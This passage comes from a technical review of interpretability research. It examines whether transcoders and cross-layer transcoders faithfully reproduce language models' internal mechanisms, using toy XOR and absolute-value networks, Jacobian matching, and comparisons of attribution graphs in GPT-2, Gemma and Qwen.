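Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the declining agreement seems to conflict with their successful case studies. They suspect several factors are responsible, and they describe ways in which the case studies are easier to pass.

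Grouping features into supernodes can average out errors. If a graph predicts a fall of 1 in each of six features, and the true changes vary around this value with a standard deviation of 1.5, a single feature falls about 75% of the time. The total for all six falls about 95% of the time if the deviations are independent. Researchers could test whether such averaging occurs by repeating published interventions and counting how many individual features move in the predicted direction.

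The case studies also mainly check whether a feature or answer became stronger or weaker. When the original changes by (3, 4) and the replacement by (0, 5), "say a capital" rises in both, so a researcher who looked only at that feature would count the prediction as correct. Comparing the predicted and actual sizes of the changes would be a harder test.

Choosing the best layer range and steering with large factors also make success more likely. Researchers could measure how much by fixing the range and factors in advance and applying them to every graph, including the ones they would not normally publish.

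Distance is another likely explanation. Ameisen and colleagues report reasonably good predictions a few layers after a perturbation but much worse ones many layers later. Predictions along a path with few steps may still be inaccurate, because a two-step path through a CLT can span most of the network's layers. Researchers could exclude the nearly automatic direct effects and plot the accuracy of the remaining predictions against the number of layers between source and target.

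The whole-state comparison may also be too strict, because it counts every direction in the network's activity, including those that later layers barely use. Comparing only the two models' final logits and their activity along the directions that features in the graph read would show whether the errors affect the proposed circuit. If agreement there stayed high over many layers, the poor overall figures would be less worrying. If it fell just as quickly, the success of the case studies would be due more to their easier tests.

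Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level but that there is substantial room for improvement, and the measurements support this. The replacement model does worst at predicting the magnitude of an effect after many layers. That magnitude matters for a claim that halving "Dallas" would lower the score of "Austin" by a particular amount, but not for a claim that "Dallas" features help to activate "Texas" features, which requires only the right connection and direction.

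### Training for agreement under perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues hope to optimize directly for mechanistic faithfulness, which ordinary transcoder training doesn't do. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread explores one way to do this in a toy model, by training the replacement's Jacobian to match the original's. Any such method would need to be tested on different perturbations from those used in training, because the replacement might match the responses it was trained on without learning the original's steps. For example, a replacement trained on changes to earlier features could be tested on changes in random directions.

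Training a replacement model to match the original's outputs more closely doesn't necessarily improve its graphs. In a 2025 study published on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for GPT-2 to make the full replacement model's token probabilities match the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Neither metric measures the response to a perturbation, so these results don't show whether fine-tuning made the transcoders more or less faithful.

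*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a test that comes closer to a perturbation. The researchers trained sparse layers to imitate R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, and then substituted them for only some of its layers, so the new layers had to work alongside the original ones. When they left out a training term called the bridging loss, the error in the internal activity stayed low but the output probabilities diverged much more. A small error in a network's internal state can therefore greatly change what later layers do, which is the opposite risk from counting errors in directions that those layers ignore.

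Researchers can also train a transcoder to respond the way they want, even if the original network responds differently. *STR* (2026) replaces one MLP layer in Gemma and Llama models with a transcoder and, with the rest of the network frozen, trains the transcoder so that steering has fewer side effects. This may make the model easier to control, but the training doesn't require the transcoder to respond to steering as the original layer did. A successful steering experiment on the retrained model would therefore be weak evidence about the original network's mechanism.

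## Toy networks whose true mechanism is known

Jonas and Kording could call their lesion results misleading because engineers had designed the processor and knew what its transistors did. Nobody knows a brain or a large language model that well. When a circuit graph conflicts with an experiment, researchers have to work out which is wrong, and when the two agree, both may be wrong in the same way. In a network small enough to design by hand, researchers can compare a transcoder's features directly with the steps the network takes. A toy network can show that a failure is possible and what causes it, but not how often it happens in a model with billions of parameters.

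### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah's toy model is a single layer that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. Two neurons per number are enough:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. No number in the list affects any other.

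Olah trained transcoders on lists whose entries were either zero or drawn at random between −1 and 1. The transcoders learned almost exactly the two neurons per number that the layer has. Olah then added copies of one list, $p$, which has 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, until it made up 5% of the training data. This time the transcoder learned a feature that is active on $p$ and writes the whole of $p$ at once. The original layer has no such unit, so an attribution graph containing this feature would give the right output but misrepresent how the layer produced it.

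The sparsity penalty explains why the feature appears. On $p$, a faithful transcoder has three active features, one for each 1 in the list. The tanh penalty charges nearly 1 for each clearly active feature, so the faithful solution costs about 3 and the memorizing feature about 1. If a share $r$ of the training data consists of copies of $p$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty, memorizing lowers the average loss by about

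$$\lambda\, r\,(3 - 1) = 2\lambda r$$

This agrees with what Olah found by varying repetition and sparsity pressure. Memorizing features formed when the product of the two was large enough, and both were necessary.

The transcoder benefits from memorizing $p$ only if its three ordinary features are inactive on $p$. In Olah's experiment, the features had rotated to make this true. For example, a feature for the first number could read $x_1 - 0.5x_2 - 0.5x_3$, which is 1 on the list (1, 0, 0) but 0 on $p$. On (1, 1, 0) it would give 0.5 instead of 1, but such lists are rare when most entries are zero. Memorizing $p$ therefore also makes the transcoder slightly misrepresent how the layer handles other lists.

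### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

On $p$ itself, the faithful transcoder and the memorizing one give the same output. They differ in how they respond to a small change, which is what a Jacobian describes. Suppose the memorizing feature's activation is $\max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which equals 1 on $p$. For the first three numbers, the Jacobians at $p$ are

$$J_{\text{original}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

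Each output of the original layer depends only on its own input, while each output of the transcoder depends on all three inputs. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. The matrices above differ by 1 in six entries, so the extra loss on $p$ is 6 before weighting. A transcoder with one active feature can't remove this loss, because the rows of its Jacobian are all multiples of a single row. It needs at least three active features to match the original, so memorizing $p$ no longer reduces the number of active features.

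Calculating whole Jacobians for a real MLP layer would be very expensive, since they have millions of entries. Olah's cheaper version nudges the input in a random direction $v$ and compares the two responses. If $v$ has length 1 and $K$ dimensions, then on average

$$K\, \lVert J_{\text{original}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2 = \lVert J_{\text{original}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

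where the right-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between entries. In the example, a nudge that raises all three numbers equally moves the transcoder's output three times too far. A nudge that raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount doesn't move it at all.

In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorizing feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly rotated. Olah presents the result as preliminary.

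A transcoder could also correct its Jacobian artificially, by learning features with steep slopes that are only just active and so add almost nothing to the output. Suppose a feature's activation is $\max(0,\; 20x - 19.9)$ and its decoder weight is 0.05. At $x = 1$ it has a slope of 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as a feature that copies $x$, but it adds only 0.005 to the output and switches off when $x$ falls to 0.995. A penalty proportional to each feature's contribution would be 200 times smaller for this feature than for the one that copies $x$.

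The tanh penalty narrows this gap because it rises steeply from zero. With $c = 100$, the penalty is about 0.46 for the cheating feature and about 1 for the honest one. Olah also suggests penalizing each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its input weights times the length of its output weights. Both features contribute 1, so cheating would not reduce that part of the loss.

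Even a faithful transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly if the original layer uses superposition. Olah considers a feature spread over ten neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. When only that feature is active, the layer should respond strongly along the feature's own direction and weakly along nine others, which belong to concepts that share its neurons. A transcoder that reproduced those weak responses would need extra active features to describe interference.

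This makes scores on real models hard to interpret. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. If superposition puts the ideal score below 1, we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the gap from 1 is error. The absolute-value model doesn't have this problem, because its layer has enough neurons to avoid superposition.

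### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

The absolute-value model has one layer, so it can't show a transcoder skipping an intermediate step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network with two MLP layers for that purpose. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. They set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

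$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1) \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$
$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1) \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

If a is true and b is false, $e = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. In the reverse case, $f = 1$. If a and b are equal, both are zero. The neurons $g$ and $h$ do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both XORs are true:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

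| a, b, c, d | Active in the first layer | Second-layer neuron |
|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, −1, +1 | e and h | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | e | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | none | 0 |

All nine values occupy separate directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. The true circuit computes the XORs from the inputs, then computes the answer from the XORs.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its eight active first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four activated on the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote both the XOR results and the final answer. The other four each activated on a case where one XOR was false.

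Such a table is possible because one step can recognize a particular combination. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$ is 1 for the first row of the table and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four such features give the correct answer on every input without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

The CLT's graph therefore shows the inputs causing the XOR results and, separately, causing the answer. To show that this is false, the researchers cut the connection between the original network's two layers, so that the second no longer received the first layer's output. The network then failed to produce the correct answer. If the layers had merely been adding to the same feature, which is the case CLTs are meant to simplify, the second layer's contribution would have survived the cut.

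A per-layer transcoder (PLT) trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but found the right circuit. Its second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and activated only when both XORs were true. The PLT couldn't take the shortcut because it has no way to write the answer from the first layer. The two transcoders would score equally on every measure of output agreement, although only one is faithful.

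### Why the loss favours the shortcut

A CLT feature that is already active can write to additional layers at little extra cost, because the penalty uses the joint length of all its decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length $r$ in each of $N$ layers, that length is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2 + \dots + r^2} = r\sqrt{N}$$

If $N$ separate features each write to one layer, their lengths add up to $rN$. If activations are equal and the penalty is proportional to length, the penalty for writing to nine layers is 3 units with one feature and 9 units with nine features.

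The tanh penalty makes the difference larger when features are strongly active, because one feature then adds about 1 to the penalty however many layers it writes to, while $N$ features add about $N$. A TopK transcoder keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the rest to zero. It also doesn't penalize extra decoders, since it limits only the number of active features.

Olah's memorizing feature lowers the loss in a similar way. It writes three outputs in one layer through a single decoder vector, while the XOR shortcut writes the outputs of two layers through decoders that the penalty treats as a single vector. In both cases, the loss is lower with one feature that recognizes a whole situation than with several that each do part of the computation.

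The CLT uses fewer units than the original only when both XORs are true, with one feature compared to three neurons. On the other 12 inputs, the CLT uses two or three features, while the original uses at most one neuron. Lange and colleagues rescaled the outputs before training, which probably explains the extra features. If they subtracted each output's average, an inactive neuron no longer corresponds to an output of zero, so the CLT has to produce a nonzero output even when the original's neurons are inactive. The square-root argument gives a reason for the shortcut, but this trained CLT doesn't separate that reason from the effects of rescaling.

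If the argument holds for real models, CLTs should put too much of their activity in early layers, which have the most later layers to write to. Lange and colleagues report preliminary signs of this in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Zhuo and colleagues let their best CLT distribute its active features freely across the layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Layer 3 had 13.8 active features per token, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last layer had 0.9. But the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, which is among the hardest layers to reconstruct. The CLT seems to be biased towards early features in that model, but it also has to reconstruct the difficult layers, and the bias doesn't empty them as it did in the toy network.

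### Objections to the XOR model

The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table needs unusually few features. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts may be infeasible with richer inputs. If their function is extended from two XORs to ten, the true circuit grows from five neurons to 21, while the number of features a table needs for the final answer grows from four to 1,024, one for each combination that makes the expression true.

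This objection narrows the result but doesn't overturn it. A CLT with 10 million features has room for large tables, and the sparsity penalty applies to active features, not to the size of the dictionary. The table also doesn't have to be complete, because a transcoder can lower its loss by storing only combinations common in its training data and calculating the rest properly. Shortcuts should therefore be most likely on frequent or memorized text, as in Olah's model, and least likely on novel combinations.

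The CLT's failure is informative even though the researchers set the network's weights by hand and gave each concept its own direction, which trained networks rarely do. They trained the CLT in the usual way, and clean directions should, if anything, have made the true circuit easier to find. But we can't tell from hand-set weights whether trained networks contain many short chains of this kind for a CLT to skip.

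The hardest objection is that if a one-step circuit gives the right answer on every input, it may not matter that the network takes two steps. On this view, a circuit is unfaithful only to the extent that it makes wrong predictions about new inputs, and Lange and colleagues should have tested values other than +1 and −1. They reply that correct predictions aren't enough for faithfulness, because a CLT is supposed to show how the network found the answer, and two different methods can give the same answer on every input, as the two sorting programs do.

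The toy network supports this reply more strongly than its 16 inputs suggest. Take the four one-step features described above, and let the inputs be any numbers between −1 and 1. If $u$ is the difference between a and b, ignoring its sign, and $v$ is the difference between c and d, the original network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v - 1) - 1\big)$$

and the one-step version computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 3)$. These are equal whenever $u$ and $v$ are at most 2, which is always true in this range. The suggested test on intermediate values would find no difference at all between the two mechanisms. Outside the range they separate. For the inputs (2, −1, 1, 1), the original gives 1 and the one-step version gives 0. The CLT that Lange and colleagues trained has different features, so it might fail sooner.

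An intervention can distinguish the original network from the one-step version on normal inputs. On the first row of the table, removing $e$ changes the original network's answer from 1 to 0, but the one-step version's answer doesn't depend on $e$. This difference matters to someone who wants to edit the network or know whether it works through an intermediate conclusion, but not to someone who only wants to predict its answers to ordinary inputs.

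### Proposed remedies

The remedy that Lange and colleagues consider most promising is to calculate the length of each layer's decoder separately and add the lengths together. A feature that writes to $N$ layers would then cost $rN$, the same as $N$ separate features. But this equality holds only if the penalty is proportional to length. With a tanh penalty, $c = 1$, and decoders of length 1 in four layers, the costs at an activation of 1 are:

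| | Joined decoders | Lengths added separately |
|---|---|---|
| One feature writing to four layers | tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 | tanh(4) ≈ 1.00 |
| Four features writing to one layer each | 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 | 4 × tanh(1) ≈ 3.05 |

The single feature still incurs about a third of the penalty. This may explain why adding the lengths made little difference to how many features were active in each layer in the one informal test so far, on CLTs for Qwen-3 models. Adding the lengths also widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the penalty harder to tune. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder before adding would remove the single feature's advantage, because it would then be penalized separately for every layer it writes to.

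Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer network, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. The limit would also prevent a feature near the input from producing an answer near the output. But it would not have prevented the failure in the XOR network, where the shortcut spans only two layers. In a deeper network, chains of short jumps could still skip steps.

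Researchers could also penalize large differences in the number of active features between layers. Lange and colleagues warn that this might make a CLT learn spurious features for layers that do little. The closest test is the version by Zhuo and colleagues with ten active features in every layer, which left only 0.6 percentage points more of the variance unexplained than the version that could distribute active features freely across layers. This doesn't show that balancing the layers makes the circuits more faithful, because ten active features in a middle layer may not represent the network's intermediate steps.

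A more direct approach would reward features for tracking the network's own neurons. Lange and colleagues have not tested this, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tries something related with PLTs by starting each feature's encoder in the direction of some neuron's input weights. After training, 92% of features in one layer were still roughly aligned with a neuron (cosine similarity above 0.5), compared with 11% after a random start, and training reached the same loss faster. However, many features in such transcoders barely move from where they start, so the alignment may reflect the starting point more than anything the transcoder learned from the layer.

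Jacobian matching might also help with skipped steps. When both XORs are true, the original's second layer responds to small changes in $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, but a CLT with no active features there doesn't. A penalty on that mismatch would push the CLT to use the second layer. It would also discourage some of the simplifications that make CLTs attractive, since a feature that legitimately writes to ten layers leaves nine of them without features that respond to their own inputs. Lange and colleagues suspect a similar tension in the CLT design itself, because a CLT can represent a concept that persists through ten layers the same way it represents a shortcut past nine of them.

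### Known neurons in a language model

Lists of numbers and logical formulas are far from natural language. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) comes closer by training a small language model on short children's stories. The model has five layers, and its neurons are readable from the start. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at once. One neuron responds to verbs of planning, another to loud noises. The researchers know which parts a transcoder ought to find, although they don't know in advance which algorithm the model uses.

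They trained a transcoder on the middle layer with the same number of features and the same sparsity, so a perfect copy was possible. The transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%. Yet when they matched each neuron with the most similar transcoder feature, their output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, with a similarity of 0.465 and an error of 3.8%. Transcoders still did better when the researchers changed the sparsity level and the training method.

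These results support the move from autoencoders to transcoders, but they also clearly show that imperfectly recovered parts can produce near-perfect output. The average may exaggerate the problem, because it gives equal weight to rarely active neurons, which a transcoder has few chances to learn. Conditions were otherwise unusually favourable, because the right number of features and the right sparsity were known, as they aren't for an ordinary model.

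*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similar experiment with a layer from Gemma 3 4B. The researchers trained a new MLP layer with the same design and width to imitate it. The copy left 2.3% of the variance unexplained, but only 72.6% of the original's neurons had a close counterpart in it. A copy one-eighth as wide left 15.2% unexplained and matched 0.9% of the neurons.

One neuron with no match in the copy responds to opening brackets. The copy compensates with neurons that respond to other punctuation and to digits. Each pushes the output slightly in the right direction, and together they reproduce part of the bracket neuron's effect. Even a layer with the same architecture can use different neurons to imitate another, so researchers shouldn't expect low error to guarantee a closer match in a transcoder, which has a different architecture and a sparsity penalty.

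### Several explanations of one network

In the cases so far, a transcoder had one right answer to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would single out one answer even if researchers could try every candidate. They trained very small MLPs on logical functions such as XOR and searched exhaustively in two ways.

In the first search, they listed every possible sub-network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed, which is how circuit evaluation defines sufficiency. They then looked for ways to label the remaining neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with each neuron's activity. One network with two hidden layers of three neurons each contained 85 perfect circuits. These had about 536 valid sets of labels per circuit on average, for a total of more than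 45,000 explanations.

The second search started from an algorithm and tested it with interventions. The researchers copied the activity of some neurons from one run of the network into another and made the corresponding exchange in the algorithm. The algorithm passed if it and the network gave the same answer after every exchange. The researchers tried two algorithms on this network, and both passed, with a total of 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

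Some of these conflicts are mild. In another of their networks, a neuron computes "not both" under one valid explanation and "both" under another, with the next step adjusted to match. A reader could reasonably call these the same account with the labels reversed. Other conflicts are about the network itself. In the same network, valid explanations differ on which of two neurons computes "at least one", and an engineer who wanted to edit this step would need to know which to change.

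As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The same effect may limit the number of explanations in language models, which have to do many things with the same weights. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

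Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one, since many were equally simple or differed by a single component. Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls a network is enough for someone with only that goal, but someone who wants to know what the network is doing needs stricter criteria, such as a causal justification for each component left out of the circuit.

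Researchers can't list every candidate circuit in a language model, but they can find several. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits for the same task that are all faithful, sparse and complete, yet barely overlap. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families, and finds that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

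Researchers can test whether such circuits are rival mechanisms or different samples of the same one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a task that involves copying a sequence of tokens. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, even when extracted repeatedly under the same conditions. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and a core shared by most of the circuits retained at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. As a control, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their method detected the difference.

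One paper concludes that its circuits were samples from a set of interchangeable descriptions, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. A difference between two graphs therefore doesn't prove that either is wrong, and researchers need to swap parts between them before deciding.

A network can have many valid explanations, but some explanations are still wrong. The one-step account of the XOR network matches all the outputs but fails when the connection between the layers is cut. Tests of this kind rule out some graphs that reproduce the outputs, though more than one graph may remain.

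## Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders that disagree about the same behaviour

In the XOR network, the per-layer transcoder (PLT) recovered the true two-step circuit, while the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced it with a shortcut. Nobody knows the true circuits of a trained language model, but researchers can train both kinds of transcoder on the same model, trace the same prompt with each and compare the graphs. When the graphs support different accounts of the same answer, at least one account is incomplete or false.

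### Seven steps or one

Ameisen and colleagues report such a case. Their 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". The PLT graph for this prompt contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, Copenhagen features in layer 1 replace the whole chain and write directly to the later layers.

The researchers compared the graphs by the average length of the paths from the input tokens to the output, weighted by influence. The average was 2.3 edges in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph, so a typical path passes through one or two features in the first and two or three in the second. The measure excludes influence that starts at error nodes. Longer paths are more likely to include an error node, so the PLT average is probably lower than it would be without them.

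Collapsing the chain means the researcher doesn't have to label seven features that all represent "Copenhagen". It also reduces what Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking, where the transcoder misses one feature in a sequence and the researcher can't trace the path any further back. If a per-layer transcoder had a 10% chance of missing the relevant feature at each step, it would capture all of a seven-step chain only 48% of the time.

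The repetition probably reflects something real in the network. In many language models, including this one, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer, and each layer divides the vector by its length before reading it. Suppose an early layer writes 2 units of "Copenhagen" into a vector of length 10, so the next layer reads 0.2. If the vector's length later reaches 40, a layer there reads only 0.05 from the same 2 units, and other layers have to add 6 more units to bring the reading back to 0.2. A PLT needs a new feature for each of these additions, while one CLT feature can make all of them.

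Collapsing is misleading when the intermediate layers do more than repeat the same features. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if it also occurs in the original network, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. If a researcher silenced the Denmark features halfway through the network, later Copenhagen activity should fall according to the PLT graph but stay the same according to the CLT graph, in which the layer 1 features have already determined it.

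### Features crowded into the first layers

Lange and colleagues became suspicious of CLTs while using them. Results that looked robust with PLTs often failed to replicate with CLTs, and steering with CLT features was often harder than expected. They had used a toy network to find a bias in which a feature that is already active can write to further layers with little extra sparsity penalty. They then looked for signs of this bias in real models.

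Researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on the 12-layer GPT-2 small under matched conditions, with 100 million tokens of web text, 10,000 features per layer, and roughly 12 to 15 active features per layer. They trained the PLTs jointly, with a single combined loss, so that joint training couldn't explain a difference between the designs. The number of active features per token (L0) was often more than three times as high in layer 0 of the CLT as in its later layers, but was similar across layers in the PLTs.

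The sparsity-penalty argument predicts this pattern, but a CLT that never skipped a step could also produce it. Suppose ten concepts appear in layer 0 and persist to the end, and each later layer computes two new ones that last only for that layer. The PLTs need ten active features in layer 0 and twelve in every later layer. A perfectly faithful CLT needs ten in layer 0 and two in each later layer, a ratio of five to one. The uneven L0 across layers shows that the CLT is consolidating repeated features, as its designers intended, but not whether it has also skipped a real intermediate step.

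The second test used attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. For each layer *n*, Lange and colleagues added up the positive edges leaving features in layers 0 to *n* and divided by the total for all layers. With PLTs, this share rose roughly in a straight line, so every layer contributed about equally. With a CLT, it jumped at layer 1, and layers 0 and 1 supplied nearly all of the total. Lange and colleagues write that the test covered 60 prompts, divided equally among memorized passages, handwritten prompts and random sentences from the internet, but the figure's caption gives 45.

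Part of this contrast comes from how the two graphs assign credit. If ten layers each write one unit of the same concept, a PLT graph assigns 10% of the total to each layer, which gives a straight line. A CLT graph assigns all ten units to the layer where the feature reads its input, which gives a jump. Even so, "nearly everything" is surprising for a whole model, because some of its concepts should first appear in the middle layers. In the CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained, several features that mattered for the acronym "DAG" were in layer 13 or later.

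The Gemma result may therefore be partly due to that particular CLT. Unlike the GPT-2 comparison, the Gemma comparison used transcoders from two different groups, so differences in how they were trained could have contributed. Separate results for the three kinds of prompt would also help. If the jump is as large for random sentences as for memorized passages, it can't be a sign that the network is retrieving memorized text.

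Evidence from other CLTs is mixed. Zhuo and colleagues use the argument about the decoder penalty to explain the excess of early features in their best CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. But they also trained a CLT with JumpReLU, the activation function that Lange and colleagues used, and it was most active in the middle of the network. Its average number of active features per layer ranged from 1.35 to 28.49, with the peak in layer 16 of 36. The penalty in that CLT depended only on how many features were active, so additional decoders did not increase it. If a low penalty on additional decoders were the main influence on where features go, this CLT's features should have been even more concentrated in early layers than those of the CLT for GPT-2.

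The difficulty of each layer seems to matter more. Zhuo and colleagues compared the number of features that their best CLT used in each layer with the error that remained when every layer had the same number of features. Across layers 5 to 27, the correlation was 0.85. They didn't train PLTs, so their results can't show how much of the remaining excess in early layers is specific to cross-layer writing.

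Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses another CLT for GPT-2 small, with about 49,000 features per layer, to trace how the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Many of the most influential features were in later layers, and the one that most strongly promoted "18" was in layer 8. The researchers selected features by their direct edges to the output, which favours late layers, so this finding doesn't contradict the L0 result. But it shows that a CLT for the same model can keep important late features.

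### What the long-range connections represent

Researchers don't know what a cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) connection across many layers corresponds to in the original network, which weakens the case against CLTs. Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open question in their study on Neuronpedia. They found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with similar numbers of parameters, although the PLTs weren't dramatically worse. However, the replacement score favours short paths whether or not they are real paths in the original network.

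One hypothesis is that MLP layers partly behave like a fixed matrix, passing on a proportion of what they read. If every layer re-emitted half of any "Copenhagen" signal, a feature in layer 1 would have predictable effects on the output of every later layer, and the CLT's extra decoders would describe those effects. The connections would then summarize a real process without hiding any interesting step.

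Lindsey and colleagues point out a problem with this hypothesis. A skip transcoder is a PLT with an added matrix that connects a layer's input directly to its output, so it should capture the same effect with fewer computing resources. On GPT-2, skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs but not significantly better replacement scores. On Llama 3.2 1B, they had some advantage over ordinary PLTs, though a smaller one than CLTs had. The researchers suspect that the added matrix also passes on errors from earlier layers, so the comparison doesn't rule out the hypothesis.

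A direct path in a graph may be accurate. In a graph that Lindsey and colleagues describe for Gemma-2-2B, as in the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, some paths run straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the route through "Texas". For any one prompt, we have to check whether the CLT has left out a step that the answer depends on.

### The MIT licence

Lange and colleagues examined in detail one prompt from the MIT licence, a short legal text that appears in a vast number of software projects. Gemma-2-2B has memorized the licence, and after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell" with almost complete confidence. The researchers wanted to know whether the model retrieves this word from memory through a separate circuit, or whether its general knowledge of English also contributes.

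The PLT graph shows two groups of late features at the word "or". One promotes words related to selling, such as "sell", "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "bake". "Sell" is the only word that both groups promote, so together they bring its probability close to 100%.

The verb features receive input from the verbs in the list and from some features for software and legal contexts. The selling features depend on a larger circuit that separately recognizes the phrase "and/or" and the context of a software licence. They also receive direct input from words specific to the MIT licence, which may be a trace of memorization. Lange and colleagues conclude from this graph that the general circuits are always active, and that a few memorized connections make up the difference between what those circuits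 would predict and the exact text.

The CLT graph also contains a feature for saying words related to selling and one that is active at exactly the commas in the licence's list of verbs. But these features connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1, which either identify individual words or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features. From this graph alone, they would have concluded that the network looks the word up without using general grammar.

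The two accounts lead to different predictions about unfamiliar text. If the network applies its general grammar even to a memorized passage, it should still continue the licence grammatically after a small change to the wording. If it only matches the passage against a stored copy, the same change could remove most of the support for any sensible continuation.

To check that the verb features weren't specific to the licence, Lange and colleagues used a language model to write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. If the features were unrelated to verb lists, the chance that all 11 active prompts would contain them would be about 1 in 14,000. However, the features missed the other nine lists, so "list of present-tense verbs" is broader than what they detect.

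The researchers then steered two of the verb features, one in layer 22 and one in layer 25, with a factor of −0.7, and the model continued the MIT licence with "selling" instead of "sell". They also made up a licence with its own list of present-tense verbs. The same features were active there, and steering them shifted the prediction towards forms such as "publishing", "printing" and "licensing".

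### How to weigh the disagreement

When two recording methods disagree about a neuron, neuroscientists have to ask what each method tends to miss. For example, the fly's Fdg neurons were silent in one of Shiu and colleagues' tests but responded in another, so their silence in the first didn't mean they were unconnected to taste. Similarly, if a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lacks a feature, that is weak evidence that the network lacks the corresponding step, especially since CLTs are known to skip steps.

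A positive finding can also be an artefact. A PLT has to represent a persisting concept again in every layer, so it can make one operation look like several. Lange and colleagues accept that the network may use a shallow lookup table for the licence, in which case the CLT would be right and the PLT's intermediate structure would be an artefact.

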